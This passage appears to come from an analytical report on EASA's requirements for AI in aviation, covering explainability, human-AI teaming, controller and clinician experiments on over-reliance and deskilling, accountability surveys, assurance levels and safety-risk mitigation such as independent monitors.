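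At Level 2A, the system itself sends the instruction unless the controller intervenes. The climbing aircraft will reach 32,000 feet in two and a half minutes, so the pilot needs the instruction well before then. To decide whether to stop it, the controller needs advance notice and a reason short enough to read in a few seconds. A full comparison of alternatives would take too long, but the controller could request it afterwards.

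The need for explanation therefore depends on the decision the human still has to make and the time available, and doesn't simply grow with the system's authority. EASA requires the developer to determine this need separately for each output that matters to the end user's tasks (EXP-10).

### What to explain, and when

Explanations have to be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) and relevant (EXP-12). EASA considers an explanation relevant if the person who receives it can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. It suggests six kinds of content, which in the example could be:

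- **Goal:** keep the two aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart.
- **Training background:** the model learned climb rates from summer traffic.
- **Reasoning:** the aircraft's weight affected the prediction more than the wind.
- **Context:** the system considered two aircraft and no storms.
- **Trade-offs:** one instruction now costs some fuel but avoids two instructions later.
- **Data sources:** the climb rate comes from radar, not from the aircraft's own report.

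No controller could read all of this during a busy shift. EXP-13 therefore requires the developer to match the amount of detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general level of trust in the system. If the system allows customisation, users should be able to adjust the detail (EXP-14). The developer also has to define when explanations appear (EXP-15) and let users request more (EXP-16).

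EASA wants the user to be informed before the system takes an action that affects the operation. For instance, a pilot should know that the system is about to lower the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the explanation can come afterwards. Some of it can also come long before, in training, because people who have learned how a system works can often explain its behaviour to themselves. EASA calls this "latent explainability".

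Trust is an awkward basis for choosing the level of detail because users who trust a system too much would get the least information for discovering a mistake. EASA reasons that users who trust a system may accept shorter explanations, while those with little trust may want more. A developer could avoid this problem by always displaying the few facts that reveal dangerous errors, such as the list of aircraft considered, and letting users adjust only the rest.

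### Explanation, confidence and interpretable design

An explanation gives reasons for a result, while a confidence value indicates how likely the result is to be right. If the system is well calibrated, about 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are correct. A controller who sees "90%" still can't tell whether this recommendation is one of the 10% that are wrong. The list of aircraft might help the controller find out, because it can be compared with the radar display.

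Developers can also make a system interpretable by design, so that people can follow the steps it actually used. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes one such system, Mallard. For each conflict, it records how it classified the problem, which strategy it selected from a ranked library, and how it changed the aircraft's plans. Controllers and instructors can replay this history step by step after an exercise.

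Simple interpretable models may miss important aspects of air traffic that a deep neural network could learn. An interpretable model can also have too many steps to follow in real time. For example, a controller may not have time to understand a plan for forty aircraft, even if every step is explicit.

### Experiments with controllers

SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, funded two projects that tested whether explanations help controllers. In the first project, MAHALO, Westin, Borst and colleagues studied 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the data from 32 (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they completed 18 short simulations in which an AI agent handled routine traffic and recommended a change of heading for one conflict.

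The recommendations imitated the individual controller, imitated the group, or came from an optimiser that ignored the controllers' habits. The display also had three versions. The simplest showed only the advised heading as a line. The next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the fullest also added text that included the system's target distance between the aircraft.

Westin and colleagues had expected controllers to respond more favourably to the fuller displays. Responses tended to be less favourable, though transparency had no significant overall effect. Their explanation is that the fuller displays made it easier for controllers to see when the system's safety margin differed from their own. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose usual margins were close to the system's typically left the optimiser's advised distance unchanged, while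 the others typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. With the simpler displays, the difference was in the same direction but not significant, so the extra information may not have caused it.

ARTIMATION, the second project, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps mostly the best. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, reports results from 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. Participants watched a conflict develop for 45 seconds, studied the proposed solution for up to a minute, and then drew their own.

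Participants saw the solution in one of three forms. A "black box" display showed the new paths, the instructions and the smallest distance between aircraft. A heat map added the safe and dangerous areas that the algorithm had explored, and a storyboard showed the solution step by step with alternatives. Participants reported understanding the black box better than the storyboard and found it more acceptable than either of the others. Their trust did not differ significantly across the three displays. In the final interviews, all 11 experts and 6 of the 10 students preferred the black box, the experts mainly because it was quick to use.

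This result is less strange than the name "black box" suggests, because the display showed the information a controller needs to check a solution and left out how the algorithm found it. The experts may have rejected information about the search rather than explanations in general. They were also more familiar with this kind of display. A measure of their brain activity leaned slightly towards the storyboard, but the difference was not significant.

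In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked British controllers to think aloud while watching two agents direct simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules, and the other, Falcon, optimises the plans of several aircraft together. The displays marked the aircraft that had influenced each decision and, for Falcon, also showed the complete plans.

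The controllers used this information to find mistakes. They noticed, for example, that Hawk was reacting to an aircraft closing on another at only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes. They found Falcon's plans useful but hard to take in. Understanding an agent did not make them trust it if it controlled traffic badly, and repeated mistakes made them more negative about it.

This is the most direct evidence that explanations can help people judge a system. However, the findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues did not compare the displays with a version that had no explanations. The controllers also observed the traffic rather than managing it. Hawk, Falcon and ARTIMATION's algorithm are not neural networks, so these two studies provide little evidence about explanations of learned behaviour.

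Explanations could also encourage over-reliance. Participants in the ARTIMATION study feared that controllers who came to trust the tool would follow its suggestions without checking them and might lose skills over time. EASA warns in its 2026 conference paper that operators may trust outputs too much or too little. But neither SESAR experiment measured how often explanations led people to accept bad advice.

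The acceptance rate alone isn't enough to answer that question. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. One controller accepts 80 correct recommendations and 8 wrong ones, while another accepts 86 correct and 2 wrong. Both accept 88, but the first accepts four times as many wrong ones. A useful experiment would include known mistakes and compare how many correct and wrong recommendations participants accept with and without explanations. It would also need a realistic workload, and pilots as well as controllers.

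Explanations are only one source of trust. In *Trustworthy AI* (2025), an ethnographic study of British controllers and instructors, Procter and Rouncefield conclude that the informal ways colleagues share and adjust their knowledge matter as much as formal training. A controller who has heard from colleagues that an agent overreacts to slow catch-ups may recognise the error without an on-screen explanation.

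### When an explanation is wrong

Saliency maps and similar post-hoc methods calculate an explanation separately, after the model has produced its output. The explanation can therefore be plausible and still misrepresent what the model did.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, provide a small example. They trained an agent to fly one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. At each step, a neural network estimates the value Q of turning left, flying straight or turning right, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. The map shows how sensitive this highest value is to each input s:

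saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

Near the no-fly zone, the map showed a strong influence from the zone's coordinates, which Mehmeti and colleagues interpret as attention to safety. But the map shows what affects the expected reward, which isn't necessarily what determines the choice. Suppose the expected rewards for turning left, going straight and turning right are 50, 48 and 40, and being closer to the target adds 10 to each. Distance to the target would appear very important even though the agent turns left either way.

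The zone's coordinates are the same on every flight, so they can't help the network distinguish one situation from another. Their apparent influence may partly reflect the random values with which training began. The team could test the interpretation by moving the zone and checking whether the agent avoids it in its new position.

EASA addresses such errors with EXP-17, which requires the developer to ensure that explanations are valid. This is the right requirement, but EASA doesn't define validity or offer a means of compliance. A developer could test an explanation by removing each factor it presents as important and checking whether the output changes. In the conflict example, if the system lists the aircraft at 33,000 feet as the reason for its advice, deleting that aircraft from the input should usually change the advice. Such tests can expose false explanations but can't guarantee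 that every explanation in service will be true.

EXP-17 also covers only the explanations for end users, who may need it less than engineers and investigators do. A controller can often check a claim about the result without knowing how the network reached it. For example, MAHALO's text stated the distance the advice aimed for, which a controller could compare with the predicted paths. Investigators need the actual cause, because a plausible but false one could lead the developer to fix the wrong fault. EASA's general definition requires explanations to be "reliable", but the development objectives include no separate requirement to show that they are.

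According to Halldale, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. This is stricter than EASA's approach and, read literally, would exclude most deep neural networks. EASA aims to open the black box only as far as practicable, and accepts that even its full learning assurance process may not make a complex network transparent enough. Where a significant risk remains, it expects the developer to add safety risk mitigation, such as an independent monitor with a conventional backup.

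## Human-AI teaming and whether people can supervise

An explanation helps only if somebody reads it, judges it correctly and still has time to respond. At Level 2, where the system makes decisions and carries them out, EASA relies on the end user to do all three. It calls this "human-AI teaming" and divides it into cooperation (Level 2A) and collaboration (Level 2B).

| | Cooperation (2A) | Collaboration (2B) |
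|---|---|---|
| Goal | The end user's own goal, which the system helps to reach | A goal that user and system have in common |
| Division of tasks | Fixed in advance | Can change during the operation |
| Shared situation awareness | Not necessary | Necessary |
| Communication | Mainly feedback on what the system decides and does | Essential, in both directions |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will probably happen next. Since a machine has no awareness, EASA uses "situation representation" for the data a system collects on the aircraft, its surroundings and the user, and for the projection it calculates from that data.

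The two forms overlap more than they appear to in the table. In its guidance on objective HF-27, EASA expects developers at both Level 2A and Level 2B to show in user trials that the system's representation matches the user's awareness. Even a cooperating system therefore needs something close to a shared understanding of the situation.

### Schemes and patterns

EASA uses the example of a system that manages an aircraft's altitude to explain the division of tasks. The system can move the horizontal control surfaces, extend the flaps, set the autopilot's altitude and adjust the thrust, but it has no access to the rest of the aircraft. These tasks make up its allocation scheme. The allocation pattern is the part of the scheme that the system performs at a given moment. In cruise, it might manage only speed to hold the altitude. In the initial climb, it might control the flaps, ailerons, thrust,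 attitude and speed.

Each task belongs to either the pilot or the system at any given time, so there are 16 ways to divide four tasks between them and 1,024 ways to divide ten. The designer of a Level 2A system chooses a few of these divisions and can test each one with pilots. At Level 2B, the division can change in flight, so the developer has to make sure that the system receives the right data under every division it might adopt, and the pilot has to remember which one currently applies.

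### A disagreement in the cockpit

EASA sets nine objectives for teaming, HF-01 to HF-09, mainly with collaboration in mind. An imagined flight shows how they fit together.

A storm has closed the destination airport. The aircraft has 3,000 kg of fuel and burns 40 kg a minute while it circles. Diverting to another airport takes 1,300 kg, and the aircraft has to arrive there with 1,100 kg in reserve. The pilot plans to wait 20 minutes for the storm to pass.

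The system maintains its own representation of the fuel, the weather and the pilot's workload (HF-01). It calculates that a 20-minute wait would leave 2,200 kg, 200 kg too little for a diversion. Under HF-05 and HF-08, it should recognise that the plan is weak and propose a better one with reasons, such as waiting no more than 15 minutes. It displays the fuel calculation to improve the pilot's awareness (HF-02) and so that the pilot and the system share the same understanding of the situation (HF-03).

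The pilot rejects the proposal because a controller has announced by radio that the runway will reopen in ten minutes, a message the system had not processed. In abnormal situations, EASA requires the system to accept the rejection and take the pilot's argument into account (HF-06). A ten-minute wait would leave 2,600 kg of fuel, enough for a diversion. The pilot then asks the system to handle the radio for the rest of the flight, which changes the task allocation pattern (HF-09).

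After 15 minutes, the airport is still closed and the pilot is still circling. HF-07 requires the system to detect poor decisions in time-critical situations and to alert and assist the user. The pilot agrees to divert, and the system asks for confirmation before it activates the new route (HF-04). This confirmation replaces the cross-check that a second pilot would make today.

The pilot could have refused at every point, since none of the nine objectives lets the system overrule the user. But the system also assesses the pilot's decisions, and it can be wrong. EASA acknowledges that a decision can only be judged by the information available to the person who made it. Without the radio message, the system would have classed a sensible ten-minute wait as an error. The pilot and the system could also agree on a wrong plan, as they would if a faulty gauge showed 500 kg too much fuel.

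### Language, errors and failures

Pilots can communicate with such a system in ordinary speech, in a restricted language like that of air traffic radio, or by gesture. Ordinary speech requires no special syntax but leaves more room for confusion. If the system announces "fuel for fifteen minutes", it may mean how long the aircraft can wait, while the pilot takes it as all the fuel on board. EASA expects the system to detect such misunderstandings from the pilot's replies and actions and resolve them (HF-12 and HF-13). It should also stay silent while the pilot is talking to someone else (HF-14) and inform users of its limits (HF-15), because human-like speech encourages users to trust it too much. If speech recognition degrades in a noisy cockpit, the pilot needs another way to communicate with the system, not just a way to mute it (HF-21).

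EASA also expects Level 2 to change the errors people make. In an error of commission, the user acts on a wrong output without checking it. EASA considers this increasingly likely from Level 1B to 2A to 2B. In an error of omission, the user leaves the system to do a task that is currently assigned to the user. Developers should make such errors less likely, design the system to tolerate them, and give users a chance to notice and correct them (HF-26 to HF-30).

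When the system fails, it should diagnose the failure, propose a solution, help the user apply it, and tell the user that it keeps a log (HF-31 to HF-34). This is feasible for a dead radio transmitter, one of EASA's examples. It is much harder when the system is running normally but producing wrong outputs, because a system that could detect all its wrong outputs could withhold them, and the user has to catch any it misses.

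### The argument for a human supervisor

EASA considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 unaffected compared with current practice, even though a Level 2 system makes some of the decisions. It doesn't set out the supporting argument in one place, but the argument needs four premises:

1. The end user notices when the system makes an error.
2. The end user understands the situation well enough to know that the system is wrong.
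3. The end user can correct the error in time.
4. The end user can therefore fairly remain accountable for the outcome.

Human-factors researchers have tested the first three in experiments. The fourth is partly a question of law and fairness, and it is hard to defend if users can't in practice do what the first three assume they can.

### Noticing the error

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students worked as air traffic controllers in a simulation. Over three half-hour sessions, 30 pairs of aircraft came into conflict, and the automation missed six of them. For half the students, the automation only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students decided what to do. For the other half, the automation resolved the conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet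 higher.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved, but the group with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to do so. An aircraft at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation in the experiment. The result partly supports an older meta-analysis, cited by Griffiths and colleagues, which found that routine work improves as automation takes over more of a task, but people respond worse when the automation fails.

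The participants were students who saw about four failures an hour. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research in which aids less than about 70–75% reliable could leave people worse off than no aid. The simulated automation was 80% reliable, only just above that range. A certified system would have to be far more reliable, but a controller who sees one failure a year has much less reason to look for the next one than a student who has just seen two in half an hour.

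The students were also 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload was one point above their own average on a ten-point scale. For fatigue, the figure was 1.40. A 2B system could take over tasks from an overloaded pilot, but this could also slow the pilot's response if the system then failed. Designers also lack a dependable signal for when to hand over tasks. In an earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues, people whose trust in the automation had risen responded more slowly to its failures, whereas in the new study rising trust went with more conflicts resolved.

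### Knowing that the system is wrong

A user can review a wrong output and still accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

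| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had full authority in EASA's sense, since the supposed AI only made suggestions. Even the most experienced group misjudged more than half the images that came with a bad suggestion. The experimenters chose the suggestions and made 30% of them wrong, an error rate few hospitals would accept in a product, so the percentages don't carry over to clinics or cockpits. But the experiment shows that expertise and the freedom to disagree are not enough to make people reject bad advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites similar evidence for current AI, from a randomised trial in which physicians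 who used a large language model for diagnosis tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

Training may help more than extra information on the display. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between ships. Participants used the aid better and performed better when the instructions explained beforehand which features of the situation it considered. In a second experiment, showing confidence estimates next to the recommendations brought no benefit. This result fits poorly with EASA's requirement that systems indicate their confidence, but it supports the agency's view that some understanding has to come from training.

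### Correcting it in time

A 12-second delay may be tolerable for a controller who has several minutes to act. The same delay would use up most of the 16 seconds an aircraft takes to descend from a 200-foot decision height to the ground. However, a trained pilot on a short final approach may respond much faster than a student who has been monitoring for an hour.

Users also need the skill to take over, and skills can fade without practice. The best recent evidence on AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI to find growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a Polish study in which the detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using AI.

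Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The seven less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of patients before they had the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. The change from the first period to the last was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. The study could have missed a modest loss because it had so few doctors, and three of the less experienced ones performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final period.

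Neither hospital study establishes how much skill people would lose working with a Level 2 system. The doctors still guided the instrument and searched the bowel themselves while the AI pointed out possible growths, much as a Level 1A system would. An air traffic controller whose system resolves conflicts between aircraft no longer practises resolving them, so the controller could lose more skill than the doctors in either study did.

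*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey in which 231 aviation professionals rated eight imagined cases from 1 to 7. In one case, set in 2035, an AI system has kept aircraft apart for years. Controllers train in a simulator every three months and intervene about once a year. Then a cyberattack disables the system in heavy traffic, and the controllers have to take over.

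About 49% of those who answered would not accept that they were ready to work without the system, while 33% would. Their average comfort with their own skills was 3.52, the lowest comfort score of any case. Many asked for regular manual practice, and some doubted that simulator sessions could replace it. These are opinions about an imagined future rather than measurements of skill, and not every respondent was a controller. Still, they suggest that the people who would have to take over don't expect a session every three months to be enough. According to Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response*, airline training managers fear that over-reliance on AI in training could cause "cognitive erosion".

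### Remaining accountable

In another case in the survey, a "Digital Executive" controller detects and resolves conflicts automatically, while a human planner coordinates traffic into and out of the sector. The digital controller fails and two aircraft come too close. Berlenga asked who should be responsible for the event and who should be accountable.

| | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
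| Air navigation service provider | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| Approval or oversight authority | 15.6% | 27.3% |
| Manufacturer | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Designer | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| Human planner | 12.6% | 5.6% |

Few respondents would hold the planner accountable for the failure of a digital colleague. This doesn't directly contradict EASA's view that accountability is unaffected, because the planner's job was to coordinate traffic, not to check every decision the system made. But it does show how much accountability depends on the job description. A developer could add supervising the digital controller to the planner's duties, and on paper the accountability would move to the planner. If the planner were too busy to supervise properly, this would shift the blame without adding any protection.

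Shared decisions could also distort the user's judgement. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (December 2025) that unclear liability may lead people to protect themselves instead of choosing the best outcome. The pilot in the fuel example had a good reason to reject the system's advice, but might have accepted the advice anyway if they had expected investigators to hold the recorded rejection against them.

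### What pilots and other professionals would accept

The two organisations say AI should only present options to pilots and "never a fixed outcome". The pilot should see how the system selected the options and the confidence level for each, then choose one or none and start any action. Pilots should also be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. De Vos (2026), in *AI Must Support, Not Replace*, calls the message clear and uncompromising.

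On EASA's scale, this would allow Level 1 systems and 2A systems that only carry out a pilot's decision. It would exclude most of what distinguishes 2B, along with any system that decides to continue a landing unless the pilot objects. Some developers already work within these limits. For example, Kairós Aeroespacial describes the pilot as the decision-maker in its cockpit system, according to AVweb.

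ECA and IFALPA argue that people notice unusual things and improvise, while an AI system may stop responding at the edge of its ODD or invent a solution without warning. They also hold that people who are accountable for an outcome need a matching degree of control. The second argument is stronger because it still holds if AI gets better at handling unusual situations. An options-only rule keeps authority with the pilot, but it would not by itself prevent errors like those in the mammogram experiment, where the radiologists made every final decision. The pilot may still choose a bad option because the system offered it.

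Other professionals seem less strict. Respondents to EASA's survey gave a system that starts a go-around by itself an average acceptance of 4.27 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. Teaming with the digital controller scored 4.71 across comfort, trust and acceptance, the second-highest result of the eight cases. The overall average of 4.4 was only slightly positive, since the midpoint of the scale is 4, not 3.5 as Berlenga treats it. Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74%) rejected at least one case, more than the roughly two-thirds that EASA announced. Respondents chose to take part, and three-quarters of them worked directly with AI, so controllers and pilots in general may think differently.

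Collaboration also depends on data that many people are reluctant to give. A system can't adapt to a pilot's workload without measuring it, and EASA suggests detecting stress in the user's voice as one way to recognise a hurried decision. ECA and IFALPA urge great caution with such monitoring and want it to be voluntary. In the survey, a system that tracks pilots' physiological data to assess workload was rated 4.18, the second lowest of the eight cases. If pilots may opt out, the developer has to show that the system is still safe without data on the pilot's condition.

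### Testing the supervisor

EASA has warned that a human "in the loop" is not enough, and its 2026 conference paper suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) likewise argues that sound principles of human oversight are unlikely to be enough on their own.

The answer affects the safety assessment directly. If c is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the user corrects in time, then

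P(uncorrected error) = P(wrong decision) × (1 − c)

Suppose the system makes a wrong decision on 1 flight in 10,000. If users correct 90% of these errors, 1 flight in 100,000 has an uncorrected error. If they correct only 45.5%, as the most experienced radiologists did, the rate is about 1 in 18,000. Conventional analysis in effect sets c, the share of errors that users correct, to 1 when pilots can recognise the problem and have time to respond. The assessment of Daedalean's landing system did this for a pilot looking out of the window.

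None of the objectives from HF-01 to HF-34 sets a minimum for c. The closest benchmark is in the guidance on HF-27, where EASA wants cross-checks between a person and a system to be at least as effective as those between two people. A developer could test this by planting errors in a simulator. If users catch all 29 of 29 independent errors, the developer can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors of that kind.

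Giving one crew all 29 planted errors would soon make it suspicious, so it would be better to give 29 crews one error each, without warning. Even this test would probably overstate how well pilots supervise a system that has worked perfectly for months, because pilots enter a simulator expecting something to go wrong.

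## How the AI level and the assurance level combine

A developer who plans simulator trials of this kind must first know which of EASA's objectives apply to the system, and how strictly. Chapter D of Issue 2 has a table of 130 objectives that shows this. To use it, the developer needs the AI level of the whole system and the assurance level of the item (the piece of hardware or software) that contains the model.

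### How the selection works

At each assurance level, an objective is required, required with independence, or optional. Independence means someone other than the person who did the work has to check it. For example, an engineer who misunderstands where a runway's usable surface ends will make the same mistake when labelling hundreds of images, and will probably approve them all in a review. A colleague who works from the labelling rules is more likely to notice the mistake.

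The AI level determines whether an objective is relevant to the system at all. Some objectives start at Level 1A and cover every system in Issue 2. Others start at 1B or 2A, or apply only at 2B. If s(o) is the level at which objective o starts, the developer of a system with AI level L and assurance level a should meet the objective when

L ≥ s(o), and o is required at a

Both conditions must hold, so a high value on one scale can't make up for a low value on the other. An objective that starts at 2B does not apply to a Level 1A display, even if an error on that display could destroy the aircraft. The developer of a 2B system can likewise skip an objective that is optional at the system's assurance level.

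The AI level and the assurance level mostly affect different kinds of work. Learning assurance is required at every AI level, so its depth depends mainly on the assurance level. Human-factors work depends more on the AI level, because operational explainability starts at Level 1B and human-AI teaming at Level 2A. A developer who turns an advisory system into one that acts therefore has much more human-factors work to do, but about the same work on data and training, unless the change also makes failures more dangerous. However, EASA also grades the human-factors objectives by assurance level.

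Human-factors objectives also account for most of the growth in the table. In Issue 1, which covered only Level 1, EASA listed 72 objectives and predicted that work on Levels 2 and 3 would add more. Issue 2 has 58 more, and 34 of them are human-factors objectives (HF-01 to HF-34). EASA expects Level 3 to add further objectives.

Some fields, such as aircraft certification, have an additional scale for information security, on which developers may assign a security assurance level from 1 to 3. If that level doesn't strictly require a security objective, the developer must negotiate with the authority about it rather than simply leave it out.

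### A critical display and a harmless decision

EASA notes that the AI level is "rather independent" of criticality and that a Level 1A application could be safety-critical. The Level 1A neural network that predicts climb and descent rates for air traffic management is an example.

Suppose an aircraft passes 10,000 feet and the network predicts a climb of 2,000 feet per minute, but the aircraft is heavy and climbs at only 1,500. After eight minutes, the prediction puts it at 26,000 feet, but it is at 22,000.

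The consequences depend on who uses the number. Traffic planners might count the aircraft in the wrong block of airspace. If the same error affects many flights, the lower block's controllers could receive 44 aircraft in an hour when they can handle 40. Their supervisor would probably see the traffic building and could open a second workstation or delay departures.

A controller's conflict display could use the same prediction. If another aircraft is flying level at 22,000 feet where the two tracks cross, the display shows 4,000 feet between them when there is none. The controller may still notice the conflict on the radar, but will have much less time to separate the aircraft. The service provider would probably need a stricter assurance level for this use. The system would remain at Level 1A, because the controller still makes every decision.

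An imagined system for managing an airliner's cruise speed has more authority, but its errors have milder consequences. It selects the speed that saves the most fuel and sets it unless the pilot objects. Conventional software keeps the speed between 440 and 460 knots. If the system wrongly chooses the lowest speed throughout a cruise of 1,800 nautical miles planned at 450 knots, the aircraft arrives about five and a half minutes late.

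| | Climb prediction for a conflict display | Automatic cruise speed |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The controller | The system, unless the pilot objects |
| AI level | 1A | 2A |
| Effect of an error | The controller relies on a separation that does not exist | A short delay and slightly more work for the pilot |
| Assurance level, assumed for the example | SWAL 2 | DAL D |
| Where most of the extra work lies | Data, training and verification | Explanations and human-AI cooperation |

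If a single scale ranked these two systems by authority, the cruise system would need more proof, although its errors are nearly harmless.

A system can also be high on both scales. Time-based separation, a case in the draft that preceded Issue 2, spaces arriving aircraft by time instead of distance. In calm air, an aircraft approaching at 140 knots takes 103 seconds to cover four nautical miles. Against a 40-knot headwind, it covers only 2.86 nautical miles over the ground in that time, so controllers can let aircraft fly closer together without reducing the time between them. But if the system spaces aircraft for a headwind that has died away, the following aircraft arrives after only 74 seconds and may fly into the wake of the one ahead.

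EASA placed this system's trajectory prediction at Level 2A, although trajectory prediction was a Level 1A function in the other case. The level depends on the purpose of the calculation, as it does for Daedalean's runway detector.

### The same person counts on both scales

The scales are partly linked because engineers may count on the crew when they rate a failure's severity. Daedalean's landing guidance, for example, needed DAL C when it advised a pilot and DAL A when it landed the aircraft alone. A higher AI level therefore tends to require a higher assurance level, unless designers replace the human check with another safeguard.

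This connection could create a loophole. Suppose a failure of a Level 2A system would be major, but the engineers classify it as minor because they expect the pilot to notice and correct it. The assurance level then falls from DAL C to DAL D. If an objective on human error is required at C but optional at D, the engineers no longer have to test their assumption about the pilot. The existing flight-deck rules would still apply on large aeroplanes, but the loophole could be more serious in air traffic control, where EASA has no binding human-factors rules for equipment design.

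An authority could close the loophole by choosing the human-factors objectives based on how severe the failure would be if nobody corrected it. The developer could still use the lower severity for the software once trials showed that people do correct it.

### The ceilings

The table in Issue 2 groups the levels of three scales (aircraft, air traffic and AL) into five columns. Levels in the same column have the same objectives. For now, EASA accepts applications only below certain levels.

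| AL | Aircraft (DAL) | Air traffic software (SWAL) | What EASA will initially accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | B | – | Nothing |
| 3 | C | 2 | DAL C only |
| 4 | – | 3 | AL 4 and SWAL 3 |
| 5 | D | 4 | AL 5, DAL D and SWAL 4 |

These ceilings are for supervised learning. For unsupervised learning, EASA's ceiling is DAL D or SWAL 4.

DAL C and SWAL 2 are in the same group, but EASA admits only DAL C. A runway display whose failure would be major could therefore go ahead, while the climb prediction in the example could not, even though both developers would have the same list of assurance objectives. EASA attributes the ceilings to limited experience and missing methods, which doesn't explain why the two levels should differ. An air traffic developer could reasonably ask EASA for a separate justification.

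The general case for a ceiling is stronger. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown machine learning is compatible with conventional development assurance up to DAL C, for selected applications. Above that, they say, standard verification is not enough. Researchers have used formal methods to prove ten safety properties of early neural networks for collision avoidance, but the computation required grows exponentially with network size. A later comparison of several tools found none that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

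*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) shows how far a developer can get at DAL C. It works through the conventional software objectives for a neural network that recognises runway signs and compares them with EASA's guidance at the time. Some correspond well. For example, one matches a combination of LM-09 and LM-10, which cover the trained model's performance and its verification against requirements. Several others have no counterpart in the guidance, which the paper suggests could indicate a gap. At least one of these has the traceability problem. Another objective is justified by the system's architecture instead of the network itself.

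The ceiling for aircraft applies to the item, and EASA adds that developers should not reduce the assurance level of any item inside the AI constituent. In conventional design, a developer can sometimes justify a lower level for an item if an independent item would catch its errors. EASA's restriction prevents a developer from meeting a DAL B requirement with two DAL C neural networks that check each other within the constituent. This is a sensible precaution because the two networks may share errors.

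EASA intends to revisit the ceilings as it gains experience, but they have changed little so far. EASA announced the same limits in Issue 1 in 2021. The agency also told Halldale that its 2025 draft specifications would initially limit the criticality of AI systems.

### Safety risk mitigation

Some risk may remain even below the ceilings. Under SRM-01, the developer first plans the work for the other building blocks, then decides whether learning assurance and explainability will be enough. If not, SRM-02 requires an extra layer of protection.

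Suppose engineers can't rule out that the runway model relies on approach lights instead of the runway. They could add a conventional monitor that uses the runway's coordinates and the aircraft's position from satellite navigation to calculate where the runway should appear in the camera image. The monitor blanks the display if the model marks the runway somewhere else. The engineers still don't know how the model finds runways, but the pilot is much less likely to receive wrong guidance from it.

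Mitigation can compensate only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, not for an incomplete safety assessment. Engineers use the assessment to decide what a monitor should detect, so mitigation wouldn't work well without a complete one. For instance, if nobody has considered that the display might freeze, the monitor may keep checking the model's latest output while the pilot looks at a runway symbol from ten seconds ago.

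The need for mitigation grows with both the AI level and the assurance level. The more severe a failure would be, the less acceptable the remaining uncertainty is. A higher AI level leaves a person fewer opportunities to correct an error, so the system has to provide the protection. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 3 uses the mitigation building block mainly for advanced automation with little or no direct human oversight.

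The collision avoidance safety net, with its table of corrections, is an unusually thorough form of mitigation. Christensen and colleagues argue that even their worst network could still be certified, because a less accurate network only makes the table bigger. In their vertical system, the table already takes up 99.4% of the storage.

An earlier safety net by Damour and colleagues (2021) also covered positions between grid points, which the newer one does not. They divided a simplified version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check whether the network's advice agreed with the original table throughout each box. Every box that failed the check, or that the tools could not settle, went into the safety net. The check covered only one moment in the encounter and fixed both aircraft's speeds, so this earlier safety net is also far from a complete product.

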